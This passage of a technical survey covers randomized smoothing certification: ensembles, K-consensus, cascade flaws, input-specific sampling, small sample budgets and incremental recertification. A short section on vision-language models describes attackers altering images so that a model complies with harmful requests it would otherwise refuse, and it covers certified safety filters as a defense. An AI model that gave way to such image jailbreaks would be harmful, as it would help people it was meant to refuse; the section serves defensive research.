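| CIFAR-10, consistency | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.752 | 36.4% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 10 | 100,000 | 0.756 | 38.6% | 0% |
| ImageNet, consistency | 1 | 300,000 | 1.060 | 24.6% | 11.4% |
| ImageNet, consistency | 3 | 100,000 | 1.108 | 28.6% | 0% |

The ensembles do better at 2σ, but they cannot certify anything at 4σ because 100,000 unanimous votes certify at most 3.8σ. ACR partly hides this difference. For the consistency-trained CIFAR-10 network, increasing the number of copies from 100,000 to a million raises ACR from 0.708 to 0.752, almost matching the ensemble's ACR. Nearly all of that increase comes from larger radii on inputs that were already very safe, and certified accuracy at 2σ rises by only 0.4 percentage points.

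All these runs use three or ten times the usual computation. To match the usual total, an ensemble of ten could use only 10,000 copies. Under the Clopper-Pearson bound, if one network has p_A = 0.90, the ensemble needs a p_A of about 0.906 to certify the same radius with a tenth of the copies. On an input where every vote agrees, the ensemble would certify a radius of 3.2σ instead of 3.8σ. So even with the same computation, an ensemble can increase the radii of moderately safe inputs while reducing those of the safest ones.

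### Running the full ensemble only when networks disagree

The networks agree on most noisy copies, so running all of them is wasteful. Horváth and colleagues introduced K-consensus aggregation to avoid this. They rank the networks by their accuracy under noise on held-out images and run the best K on each noisy copy. If those K networks choose the same class, the ensemble returns it without running the others. Otherwise, it runs every network and averages all the logits.

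For ten consistency-trained ResNet110s on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the results were:

| Aggregation | Average networks run per copy | ACR |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 0.546 |
| K = 2 | 3.1 | 0.576 |
| K = 3 | 4.4 | 0.581 |
| K = 5 | 6.3 | 0.583 |
| Full ensemble | 10 | 0.583 |

With K = 5, certification was 1.59 times as fast and ACR did not fall. With K = 2, it was 3.25 times as fast and 81% of the ensemble's gain remained.

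A smaller ensemble can save more computation. An ensemble of fifty ResNet20s with K = 2 runs about 7.7 networks per copy and reaches an ACR of 0.544. An ensemble of three reaches the same ACR by running all three networks on every copy. The larger ensemble's reported 6.5-fold speed-up is relative to running all fifty networks, which is an inefficient use of computation.

K-consensus is sound because it is part of the base classifier f. It returns one class for each noisy copy, and the randomized smoothing proof does not depend on how f chooses that class. CERTIFY counts these classes as votes and certifies the smoothed version of the K-consensus rule. The certificate does not cover the full ensemble, because the remaining networks can outvote the first K even when those K agree. The certificate applies only if the deployed classifier uses the same networks, order and K.

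Cascading ensembles are a superficially similar shortcut, but they are unsound. A cascade runs several classifiers, each with its own certifier, and returns the first certified answer. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the cascade's certificate can be wrong even when every individual certificate is correct. Suppose that at an input x the first classifier gets no certificate, and the second is certified for "cat". At a nearby input x′, the first classifier may be certified for "dog". The cascade's answer then changes from "cat" to "dog" within the radius certified at x.

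Mangal and colleagues attacked published cascades for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. They found adversarial examples for up to 88% of the inputs that a cascade had classified correctly and certified. One cascade correctly classified and certified 97% of test images, but its accuracy under attack was 11%. K-consensus avoids this problem because it combines the networks before certification instead of reusing their individual certificates.

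### When an ensemble saves computation

Running k networks takes k times as long per noisy copy, so CERTIFY took 41.2 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images with ten ResNet110s. Horváth and colleagues recover much of this by combining CertifyAdp with K-consensus. The table shows their consistency-trained networks at σ = 0.25, with times calculated from the measured hours and speed-ups:

| Method | Certified at 0.25 | Time | Certified at 0.75 | Time |
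|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, CERTIFY | 65.8% | 4.1 h | 46.4% | 4.1 h |
| One network, CertifyAdp | 66.0% | 7 min | 46.4% | 46 min |
| Ten networks, CERTIFY | 70.4% | 41 h | 51.6% | 41 h |
| Ten networks, CertifyAdp, K = 5 | 70.4% | 37 min | 52.0% | 4.1 h |

With CertifyAdp, a single network is about five times as fast as the ensemble with both shortcuts, but the ensemble certifies 4 to 6 percentage points more of the images. Horváth and colleagues emphasize that the ensemble can be faster than a single network that uses CERTIFY instead.

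K-consensus makes no measurable difference to certification time at a radius of 0.25, but at 0.75 it raises the speed-up from 5.8-fold to 10-fold. At the larger radius, the networks agree on most of the inputs that need many samples.

A higher p_A can also move inputs away from the threshold for a target radius, so that CertifyAdp decides them sooner. At radius 0.25, the full ensemble needed about 1,500 noisy copies per image and the single network about 2,950. The ensemble still took more computation, because it ran ten networks on each copy. At radius 0.75, the counts were almost the same, at 17,600 for the ensemble and 18,800 for the single network.

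Replacing a large network with an ensemble of small ones can reduce the total certification time. A ResNet20 takes a fifth of the time of a ResNet110, so three take about 2.5 hours for the 500 images, 40% less than the ResNet110's 4.1. With consistency training at σ = 0.25, the three ResNet20s have nearly the same average certified radius (ACR) as the ResNet110, 0.544 against 0.546. With noise-only training, the ensemble has a higher ACR, 0.486 against 0.450. Part of the saving comes from the smaller architecture, since a single consistency-trained ResNet20 reaches an ACR of 0.528 in 0.8 hours.

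Training the ensemble adds computation, but only once. Each consistency-trained ResNet110 took 3.3 hours on one GPU, so ten take 33. Adversarial training at σ = 0.25 took 103 hours per network, or more than 1,000 GPU-hours for ten. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) identifies the added storage and computation as the main drawback of these ensembles, and proposes a single network with several output heads, which needs less of both.

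### Reducing variance with a single network

In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) try to make outputs steadier without extra networks. CERTIFY counts each noisy copy as a whole vote, which can exaggerate small fluctuations in the network's scores. If the score for "cat" varies between 0.45 and 0.55 in a two-class problem, the vote can keep flipping between 0 and 1. Their method, LVM-RS, instead averages soft scores between 0 and 1, and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest average.

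Soft scores vary less, but they narrow the gap between classes, which can reduce the radius. A temperature setting controls this trade-off. LVM-RS tries 50 temperatures and three ways of converting logits to scores on a small first batch, chooses the combination with the largest estimated radius, and then draws a fresh batch for the certificate.

The Clopper-Pearson bound applies only to yes-or-no votes, so Delattre and colleagues use the empirical Bernstein inequality, which becomes tighter when the observed scores vary little. With sample variance S, it subtracts this amount from the average score:

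√(2S ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

They tested LVM-RS on the denoiser-and-classifier combination of Carlini and colleagues, using equal numbers of noisy copies and choosing the best noise level for each radius. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 copies, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 29.9% to 32.4%, while the time per image was almost unchanged at 7.1 seconds. On ImageNet, with 10,000 copies, certified accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.9% at radius 1.0 but only from 69.6% to 69.8% at 0.5. The time per image increased from 6.46 to 7.03 seconds.

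The gains are smaller than those of the best ensembles, but they require almost no extra computation. The Bernstein bound's weakness is its second term, which remains even when the scores do not vary. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, this term limits the radius to about 2.9σ, compared with 3.2σ for Clopper-Pearson. The paper nonetheless reports that LVM-RS certified 14.3% of ImageNet images at radius 3 with σ no higher than 1. The printed formula cannot certify that radius at those noise levels, so the experiment must have used a different bound for at least some images.

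A follow-up, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025), can certify a larger radius from the same votes by bounding the runner-up's probability separately instead of replacing it with 1 − p_A. This helps most when noise spreads the votes over many classes. If the top class has probability 0.45 and the runner-up 0.20, the formula using 1 − p_A certifies nothing, while the two-class formula gives a radius of 0.36σ before accounting for sampling error.

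The usual way to bound every class at once is to divide α by the number of classes. On ImageNet, this reduces the error allowance for each class from 0.001 to 0.000001, which doubles the number of unanimous votes needed for a given radius. Delattre and colleagues use a first batch to group the rarely chosen classes into one bucket. If three buckets suffice (the top class, the runner-up and everything else), each gets an allowance of α/3, and the number of unanimous votes needed is 16% higher than with the full α.

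## 2021 to 2022: a sample size chosen for each input

CertifyAdp gives a yes or no at one target radius. Finding the radius itself offers no such threshold for stopping, because each further batch of votes tends to raise the lower bound a little. Using fewer samples then means accepting a smaller radius. The simplest way to do this is to cut the sample size equally for every input, for example by running CERTIFY with 25,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed an alternative called Input-Specific Sampling (ISS). The user sets how much radius each input may lose, and the algorithm looks for the smallest sample size that stays within that limit.

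### Absolute and relative decline

Suppose that exactly a share p of n votes goes to the top class, and let R(p, n) be the radius that CERTIFY would then report. It is zero if CERTIFY abstains. With N for the full budget, usually 100,000, the two kinds of loss are

absolute decline = R(p, N) − R(p, n),

relative decline = 1 − R(p, n)/R(p, N).

The user chooses one of the two definitions and sets a limit ε. Both hold the vote share fixed while n changes. Cohen and colleagues made the same assumption in 2019 to project how certified accuracy would change with the sample size.

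Chen and colleagues give an example with 100,000 copies to divide between two inputs, one with p_A = 0.51 and the other with p_A = 0.99. A uniform rule gives each input 50,000 copies, while ISS gives the first about 35,000 and the second about 65,000. Under the uniform rule, the first input's radius is 0.005σ smaller than its full-budget radius, and the second's is 0.015σ smaller. Under ISS, each is about 0.009σ smaller.

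An input with p_A near 0.99 needs more noisy copies than one with p_A near 0.51, even though its p_A is easier to estimate. With 50,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.0015 below the observed share at 0.99 and about 0.007 below it at 0.51. But Φ⁻¹ is much steeper near 1, so an error of 0.001 in p_A changes the radius by 0.0375σ at 0.99 and by only 0.0025σ at 0.51.

An equal absolute decline can affect inputs very unequally. The full budget certifies only 0.013σ for the input with p_A = 0.51, so losing 0.009σ takes away two thirds of its radius. The other input loses 0.4%. A relative limit protects small radii better, but it requires many more samples near one half. The definitions give these sample sizes for N = 100,000 and α = 0.001:

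| Share of votes | Absolute limit 0.05, σ = 0.25 | Absolute limit 0.05, σ = 1.0 | Relative limit 5%, any σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 90,000 |
| 0.60 | 350 | 4,000 | 26,000 |
| 0.90 | 600 | 6,300 | 4,400 |
| 0.99 | 2,300 | 17,500 | 5,700 |
| 0.999 | 8,700 | 40,500 | 13,000 |
| All votes agree | 45,000 | 82,000 | 47,000 |

The zeros are for inputs whose full-budget radius is below 0.05. Abstaining on them reduces the radius by less than the limit, although it removes their certificates.

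An absolute limit of 0.05 is also much looser at a low noise level, since it is 5% of the largest radius CERTIFY can report at σ = 0.25 but 1.3% at σ = 1.0. Even with the looser limit, unanimous inputs still get almost half of the full budget. ISS therefore saves least on networks whose predictions are most consistent under noise, whereas CertifyAdp quickly reaches a decision on inputs to these networks when the target radius is small.

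### How the algorithm picks n

ISS first builds a table like the one above, on a much finer grid. For each possible p_A, it finds the smallest n that keeps the decline within ε. The table depends only on σ, α, N and ε, so building it takes no forward passes and the same table works for every image.

For each input, ISS then runs the base classifier on a small pilot batch of noisy copies. The pilot votes determine the guessed class and a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for its probability. ISS looks up the sample sizes for the two ends of this interval and uses the larger. It then draws the remaining copies, computes the usual lower bound from all the votes, and reports the radius.

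Checking only the two ends of an interval of p_A works because the required n is always largest at one of them. Under an absolute limit, n rises with p_A, so the upper end needs the most samples. Under a relative limit, n falls and then rises again, as the last column of the table shows, so either end may need the most.

The pilot size matters because a wide interval leads to an unnecessarily large sample. Take an input with p_A = 0.99, σ = 1.0 and an absolute limit of 0.05, which would need 17,500 copies if p_A were known. If exactly 99% of the pilot votes agree and the interval has 99.9% confidence, ISS would choose:

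| Pilot copies | Upper end of the interval | Total copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 0.9999 | 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 29,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.993 | 20,000 |

A pilot of 100 copies saves little on this input because 99 votes out of 100 are consistent with a p_A very close to 1. A pilot of 10,000 is larger than necessary for some other inputs, since one with p_A = 0.60 needs only 4,000 copies in total.

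### Measured savings

On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, certification took 962 minutes with the full budget and 250 minutes with ISS at a permitted decline of 0.05, making ISS about 3.8 times as fast. If time is proportional to forward passes, ISS used about 26,000 noisy copies per image on average.

Chen and colleagues compared ISS with a uniform cut in sample size that also took 250 minutes. ISS reached an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for the uniform cut. They report a more than threefold speed-up on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at the same permitted decline, and a higher ACR than uniform sampling across a wide range of settings.

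These savings are smaller than CertifyAdp's largest, but ISS returns a radius for each input, so a single run still gives the whole certified-accuracy curve. Few others had worked on the problem by then, and the survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) calls the area "virtually untouched". It describes ISS as a move from input-agnostic to input-specific sampling.

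### The decline limit is approximate

ISS limits the decline under the idealized assumption that the observed vote share is the same at n samples as at N. In practice, this share fluctuates, especially in smaller samples.

At σ = 1.0, an input with p_A = 0.90 needs about 6,300 copies to keep the typical decline in radius to 0.05. The observed share then has a standard deviation of 0.0038, and a change of that size moves the radius by about 0.02. The decline therefore exceeds 0.05 in about half of runs and 0.07 in about one in six. The pilot adds some margin by pushing n above the minimum, but it also adds some risk because the true p_A occasionally lies outside the pilot's interval.

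Voráček therefore describes this way of controlling the decline as heuristic, and later used confidence sequences to control it with a proven guarantee. A decline larger than the user allowed reduces the certificate's quality, but the certificate remains true.

### Reusing the pilot votes

CERTIFY's soundness guarantee requires that both the class and n be fixed before the counting starts. ISS uses the pilot votes to choose both and then counts those votes again in the final bound, so the Clopper-Pearson proof does not cover it. *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials* (2017) treats a sample size that depends on the observations as a different problem, where the procedure itself must be designed to reach the required coverage.

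The same problem arises in clinical trials. Graf, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials*, consider a trial whose organizers look at the first results, choose how many more patients to enrol, then pool all the data and apply the ordinary test. With one treatment group and one control group of equal size, the error rate can rise from 1% to 2.67%, or from 5% to 11.46%. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* also warns that such changes may double the intended error rate.

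Those are worst cases, in which the organizers choose whatever sample size makes a false positive most likely. They would add few patients after a lucky first stage and many after a slightly disappointing one. ISS with an absolute limit does the reverse, choosing a larger n after a pilot with unusually many votes for the top class, which dilutes the lucky votes. If the vote shares are treated as normally distributed, a rule that always draws more copies after a better pilot keeps the error at or below α. With a relative limit, a better pilot can lead to a smaller n, so the error can exceed α, though only slightly if the pilot is a small part of the total.

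Reusing the votes that chose the class is probably more harmful. Suppose two classes each have a probability of one half, so any certificate would be false. The pilot selects whichever class happens to be ahead, and that class's lead then counts toward the final bound. At σ = 1.0 and an absolute limit of 0.05, a pilot of 1,000 copies would lead to a total of about 3,900. A normal approximation puts the chance of a false certificate at about 0.0019, nearly twice the stated 0.001.

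For a fixed total number of copies, this effect can at most double the error, because no more than two classes can have a probability of one half. It also disappears when one class is clearly ahead, since the pilot then almost always chooses the same class. The effect is therefore small on ordinary images. But an attacker can search for inputs where two classes are nearly tied, and a pointwise guarantee must hold for those inputs too.

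### Two ways to repair the guarantee

The simplest fix is to discard the pilot votes and draw all n copies afresh, as CERTIFY does after its first batch and Horváth and colleagues do at each stage of CertifyAdp. The Clopper-Pearson bound then fails with probability at most α whatever the pilot result, and therefore at most α overall.

This requires one extra pilot per input. With a pilot of 1,000 copies and an average of 26,000 copies per input, sampling increases by about 4%. If the total must stay the same, the input with p_A = 0.90 would have 5,300 counted votes instead of 6,300 and would lose a further 0.006σ of certified radius.

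The other fix keeps the pilot votes but splits the error budget, as CertifyAdp does among its stages. The user chooses a short list of s sample sizes in advance and computes every bound with an error allowance of α/s. The algorithm may then use the pilot to pick a size from the list. The class still has to come from a separate small batch, as in CERTIFY.

At a 90% share, certifying the same radius takes about 27% more votes with four permitted sizes and about 45% more with ten. A fine table like the one ISS uses has many more possible sizes, so dividing the budget among all of them would take even more votes. Drawing fresh samples takes fewer votes unless the pilot makes up a large part of the total.

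### What ACR rewards

The comparison of 0.958 with 0.917 uses ACR, which favours the way ISS distributes samples. ISS allocates most of them to inputs with p_A close to 1, and Sun and colleagues found that these inputs dominate ACR.

They also prove that their useless classifier, which always returns the same class, can reach any ACR with a large enough sampling budget. ISS would give this classifier nearly the maximum number of samples on every image.

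Sun and colleagues also trained networks to exploit ACR. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, they discarded the 42% of training images that the network found hardest, showed it the easier ones more often, and searched for noise that would make it misclassify those easier images. ACR rose from 0.534 with ordinary noise training to 0.844, a record at the time. The smoothed classifier's test accuracy fell from 51.5% to 42.0%, while the share of test images certified at radius 2.5 rose from 2.3% to 16.1%. They acknowledge that gains at large radii are real progress, but ACR does not show the losses at other radii.

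Their survey covers 13 papers. Seven of them, including the one by Chen and colleagues, claim the best results based on average certified radius (ACR) without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

The sampling formula suggests that ISS does better than a uniform budget on inputs with large certified radii and can do worse on others. At σ = 1.0, a uniform budget of 26,000 copies cannot certify any radius above 3.46, so an input with unanimous votes loses 0.35 compared with the full budget. ISS limits that loss to about 0.05. For an input with p_A = 0.90, the uniform budget loses 0.016, while ISS may lose 0.05. If the pilot were perfect, the two methods would lose the same amount at a full-budget radius of about 2.6.

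Sun and colleagues report that, with the full budget, an ImageNet network at the same noise level correctly classifies and certifies 41.6% of images at some radius, 21.0% at 2.5 and 14.2% at 3.5. These results suggest that, on such a network, about half of the certified images would get a larger radius from ISS and the other half from the uniform cut.

At radius 3.5, the uniform cut would certify nothing, while ISS would keep most of the 14.2%. At radius 1, the uniform cut would certify only about 0.3 percentage points more than ISS, or one or two images out of 500. ISS is therefore the better choice for someone who needs the largest radii or the whole curve.

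Sun and colleagues suggest replacing ACR with the distribution of p_A over the test set, from which one can calculate certified accuracy for any sampling budget. This works for comparing networks but not for comparing ISS with a uniform cut, because both use the same network and so have the same distribution. Their other suggestion, comparing certified accuracy at each radius, applies here.

By that standard, a user who needs only modest radii can do better by reducing the sample size uniformly. With 10,000 copies per input, the certified radius shrinks by only about 0.03σ when the top class gets 90% of the votes, and by even less for inputs with smaller radii. The ImageNet run that took 250 minutes with ISS would take about 97 minutes.

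## 2023 to 2025: certifying with a small fixed budget

Seferis, Kollias and Burton (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing (almost) in Real Time?*, used far fewer than 10,000 samples for every input, aiming to certify inputs almost as fast as they arrive. They found that the average certified radius (ACR) does not fall very much even with a hundredth of the usual samples. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, added a formula that predicts the drop in ACR, which they put at about 20% with 10 to 100 times fewer samples.

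The method is CERTIFY with a smaller n. With 1,000 copies, the ImageNet certificate that took 110 seconds in 2019 would take a little over one second. Seferis and colleagues are interested in self-driving cars, whose developers would have to certify many representative scenes and repeat this after every update to the network.

### Predicting the loss

The derivation starts with the Clopper-Pearson lower bound L, which has no simple closed formula. For 30 or more samples, a normal approximation puts it on average at

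L ≈ p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n).

Here z is 3.29 for α = 0.001, which is the value for a two-sided interval. CERTIFY uses a one-sided bound, for which z is 3.09, so the formula overstates the gap by about 6%.

The radius is σΦ⁻¹(L), and Φ⁻¹ has no closed formula either. Seferis and colleagues use an approximation that Haim Shore published in 1982:

Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 5.063 [p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135], for p ≥ 0.5.

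It is accurate to within 1% up to about p = 0.999. Substituting L into it and keeping only the terms proportional to 1/√n gives, for a single input,

R(n)/R(∞) ≈ 1 − Θ(p_A) · z/√n,

where R(n) is the expected radius with n samples and

Θ(p) = 0.135 · [p^−0.365 (1 − p)^0.5 + p^0.5 (1 − p)^−0.365] / [p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135].

To get from one input to a whole test set, one has to know how p_A varies across inputs. Histograms for several networks showed most inputs concentrated near 1. Seferis and colleagues therefore assume that p_A is at least 0.8 everywhere, treat Θ as a constant over that range, and arrive at

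average radius with n samples / average radius with unlimited samples ≈ 1 − 1.64 z/√n.

If p_A is instead spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the constant is 2. The noise level σ cancels out in both cases.

At α = 0.001, the formula with 1.64 predicts that 46% of the unlimited-sample radius remains with 100 copies, 83% with 1,000, 95% with 10,000 and 98% with 100,000. Going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 should therefore reduce the average radius by about 16%.

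### The loss for individual inputs

Θ is not really constant. It is about 1.3 at p_A = 0.95 and 1.6 at 0.99, but 2.8 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound shows how much the loss varies between inputs, assuming that each gets its most typical vote:

| p_A | Radius, 1,000 copies | Radius, 100,000 copies | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13σ | 0.24σ | 47% |
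| 0.90 | 1.11σ | 1.26σ | 12% |
| 0.99 | 1.98σ | 2.29σ | 14% |
| 0.9999 | 2.46σ | 3.49σ | 29% |

The predicted 16% is slightly pessimistic for the two middle rows. An input with p_A = 0.60 loses almost half its radius, but the loss is only 0.11σ, so it hardly affects the average radius.

The error at 0.9999 matters more. With 1,000 copies, such an input usually gets a unanimous vote. The normal approximation estimates the sampling error from the observed split, so its estimate is zero when the vote is unanimous. The exact bound still allows for error in that case, which caps the radius at 2.46σ. A network whose votes are nearly unanimous on most inputs will therefore lose much more than 16%.

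The same cap makes the prediction for certified accuracy less reliable at large radii. Seferis and colleagues calculate that if p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a budget of n copies lowers certified accuracy by at most z/√n, or about 10 percentage points for 1,000 copies. In their experiments, the drop averaged over all radii stayed below this limit, but the drop at a single large radius can exceed it. Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet images at radius 3 with σ = 1.00, whereas with 1,000 copies no image could be certified at that radius.

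### Measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Seferis and colleagues tested the formula on the networks that Cohen and colleagues had released, using 500 images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, these shares of the average radius at 10,000 copies remained:

| Copies | Predicted | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | below zero | 23% | 23% | 24% | 22% |
| 100 | 49% | 51% | 53% | 55% | 55% |
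| 250 | 70% | 65% | 67% | 71% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 81% | 83% | 86% | 87% |

The prediction is close for a formula that uses no information about the network. It is too pessimistic below 100 copies, where its approximations are inaccurate, and somewhat too optimistic at 1,000. The loss also depends on σ, contrary to the formula. Going from 10,000 copies to 1,000 caused a 19% loss at the lowest noise level and a 13% loss at the highest, probably because less noise leaves more inputs with nearly unanimous votes.

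The ImageNet results are harder to read:

| Copies | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.208 | 0.326 | 0.425 |
| 500 | 0.301 | 0.471 | 0.603 |
| 1,000 | 0.333 | 0.602 | 0.663 |
| 10,000 (as labelled) | 0.477 | 0.734 | 0.875 |

The last row probably holds results for 100,000 copies. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 copies can raise an input's radius by at most 0.74σ, which is 0.184 at σ = 0.25. This network classifies about 67% of ImageNet images correctly, so its average radius could rise by at most about 0.12, but the table shows a rise of 0.144. The paper's discussion also describes the ImageNet comparison as one between 100,000 copies and 100. The value 0.875 exactly matches what Horváth and colleagues measured for a single noise-trained ResNet-50 at σ = 1.00 with 100,000 copies.

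The value 0.602 also looks like a misprint, because going from 500 to 1,000 copies could not raise the average that much even if the votes on every image were unanimous.

If the last row refers to 100,000 copies, cutting the number of copies a hundredfold, to 1,000, reduced the average radius by 30% at σ = 0.25 and 24% at σ = 1.00, compared with a predicted 16%. A thousandfold cut, to 100 copies, reduced it by 51% to 56%, close to the predicted 53%. The advertised loss of about 20% fits a tenfold cut on CIFAR-10 better than the hundredfold cut in the paper's title.

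### The certificate remains exact

The certificate does not need any of these approximations. The guarantee that Cohen and colleagues prove for CERTIFY holds at every n, so 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of 1.50σ with the same 99.9% confidence as a run with 100,000 copies. The formula is only needed to predict the average loss in radius. Seferis and colleagues also suggest measuring a network's robustness with 100 copies per input and extrapolating to larger budgets, but the extrapolated radius is an estimate and is not certified.

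The algorithm printed in the 2024 paper slightly weakens the guarantee because, like ISS, it uses the same votes to pick the top class and to compute the bound. Using a separate batch of 100 copies to pick the class, as CERTIFY does, would fix this, but it would double the computation when n is only 100.

With only two classes, halving α is more efficient. Each class's bound then has at most a 0.05% chance of being too high, so the total chance of error is at most 0.1%. For 100 unanimous votes, halving α lowers the radius from 1.50σ to 1.45σ.

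### Using the formula to stop early

The formula can also estimate the radius that unlimited sampling would give, by dividing the measured radius by 1 − 1.64 z/√n. If that estimate is below the radius the user needs, taking more samples probably won't help.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the user needs a radius of 0.75. An input gets 900 of 1,000 votes, which certifies a radius of 0.56. The estimated limit is 0.56/0.83, or about 0.67, so the user stops. This is correct because an input with p_A = 0.90 has a true certified radius of 0.64, which is below 0.75.

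The rule can also stop too soon. If all 1,000 votes agree, the certified radius is 1.23 and the estimated limit is 1.49. A user who needs a radius of 1.55 would give up, although 10,000 unanimous votes would certify 1.60. CertifyAdp's early abort limits the chance of this mistake. A user who continues has to divide the error budget between the two looks, as in CertifyAdp.

### Vision-language models

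Small budgets matter most for models that are slow to run, such as vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and write an answer word by word. Attackers can alter the image so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended smoothing to these models in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*.

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over a fixed set of classes, but free-form answers have no such set. A model may word its refusals differently for two noisy copies of an image, and counting each wording as its own class would split the vote. Seferis and colleagues therefore add an oracle, a second language model that labels each answer harmful or harmless. They keep the prompt fixed, add Gaussian noise to the image, generate an answer for every noisy copy, and count the labels. If "harmless" wins,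 the usual formula gives a radius within which no change to the image can overturn that majority.

The base classifier here is the model and oracle combined. Language models usually generate text partly at random, but the proof still holds because Cohen and colleagues stated it for random functions as well as deterministic ones. However, the smoothed system returns only a verdict, not a readable answer.

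Seferis and colleagues describe two other ways to obtain classes. A model that controls a robot may already choose from a short list of commands, such as opening a gripper. For general questions, the oracle can group answers with the same meaning, and the largest group is selected. Their experiments test only the harmful-or-harmless version. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a medical model by extracting the final answer from each response and taking the most frequent one.

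The oracle makes mistakes, so its labels can differ from the truth. Suppose it mislabels a share ε of answers, with ε below one half and the same in both directions. If a share p of the answers is truly harmless, the oracle labels a share q = ε + p(1 − 2ε) harmless. A lower bound on q then gives a lower bound on p:

p ≥ (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.05 and a lower bound of 0.90 on q, at least 94% of the answers are harmless. These errors move the vote towards one half, so a user who does not know ε can safely use the bound on q unchanged.

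This relies on the errors being symmetric. An oracle that misses 20% of harmful answers but never mislabels a harmless one would label 56% of answers harmless when only 45% are. With enough samples, the system would certify that most answers are harmless, which is true of the oracle's labels but not of the answers.

### Results with 100 to 10,000 copies

The main experiment used LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with Gemma 2 as the oracle. It covered 40 harmful prompts at σ = 0.5 and budgets of up to 10,000 noisy copies. With 100 copies, the average certified radius was about 60% of its value with 1,000 and about 50% of its value with 10,000. The formula predicts 56% and 49%. Certified accuracy fell less, by around 10% relative to 1,000 copies and 15% relative to 10,000.

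On four A100 GPUs, certification took about 1.6 seconds with up to 50 copies, because the GPUs can process that many at once in about the time one answer takes. It took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. At that rate, 100,000 copies would take about an hour per image and prompt. Seferis and colleagues note that a commercial service may not get the same benefit, since it already fills its batches with requests from different users.

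On one of the prompts, LLaVA gave mostly harmful answers, so no certificate was possible. A handful of copies was enough to predict this.

Seferis and colleagues conclude that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples suffice "with minimal loss". Using fewer samples does save time, but losing half the radius is not minimal, and they did not run the 100,000 copies needed for a thousandfold comparison. They found similar agreement with the formula for Llama 3.2, whose votes are closer to unanimous. But those runs stopped at 1,000 copies, so they could not show the extra radius that larger budgets give such a model.

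The certified changes are also small. With 100 copies and σ = 0.5, the radius cannot exceed 0.75, while a change of one brightness step out of 255 to every value in a 224-by-224 colour image has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5. Even with 10,000 unanimous votes, the certified radius would be only 1.6, just enough to cover that change.

### Attacks on the text

These certificates assume that the attacker does not change the prompt. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a harmless image and a harmless text can be harmful together. Separate certificates for the image and the text do not guarantee the combined decision, because an attacker can stay within both limits and still change it. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly changes words in the text. It certifies a safety filter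 against a limited number of word changes combined with an image change of limited norm.

The certificate guarantees that an input the filter flags as unsafe will stay flagged. The filter flags an input when the share of "unsafe" votes exceeds a threshold τ, which is set well below one half. For changes to the image alone, the certified radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), where p_A is the probability of an "unsafe" vote. At p_A = 0.90, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the radius from 1.28σ to 2.56σ without more samples, but the filter also flags more harmless inputs.

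## 2023 to 2024: recertifying a quantized or pruned network from earlier samples

A certificate applies to one particular network, and developers often change a network after certifying it. With 100,000 noisy copies per input, certifying each new version from scratch takes hours even on a small test set. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proposed reusing the work done for the old version. Its method, Incremental Randomized Smoothing (IRS), runs the new network on noise that the old network has already processed and counts how often the two disagree. If they rarely disagree, most of the old certified radius carries over.

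The paper's headline figure is a 4.1-fold speed-up, but the average speed-ups for quantized networks are mostly between 1.2-fold and 3-fold. For some heavily pruned networks, IRS is slower than certifying from scratch.

### Why a compressed network needs new certificates

Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers (int8) instead of 32-bit floating-point values. Pruning removes the weights that contribute least, often those closest to zero. Both make a network smaller, so it runs faster or fits on a phone or camera.

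The compressed network usually gives the same answer as the original, but some of its predictions on noisy inputs change, and the certified radius depends on those predictions. If p_A, the probability of the top class under noise, falls from 0.95 to 0.94, the largest provable radius falls from 1.64σ to 1.55σ, and a certificate for 1.64σ no longer holds. Xu and Singh (2025) warn in *Compression Aware Certified Training* that compression frequently makes networks less robust.

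Developers also tend to try many versions before choosing one. They may quantize some layers more coarsely than others or prune different shares of the weights, and some tools search these combinations automatically. To find the most robust version, developers have to certify them all.

### The disagreement bound

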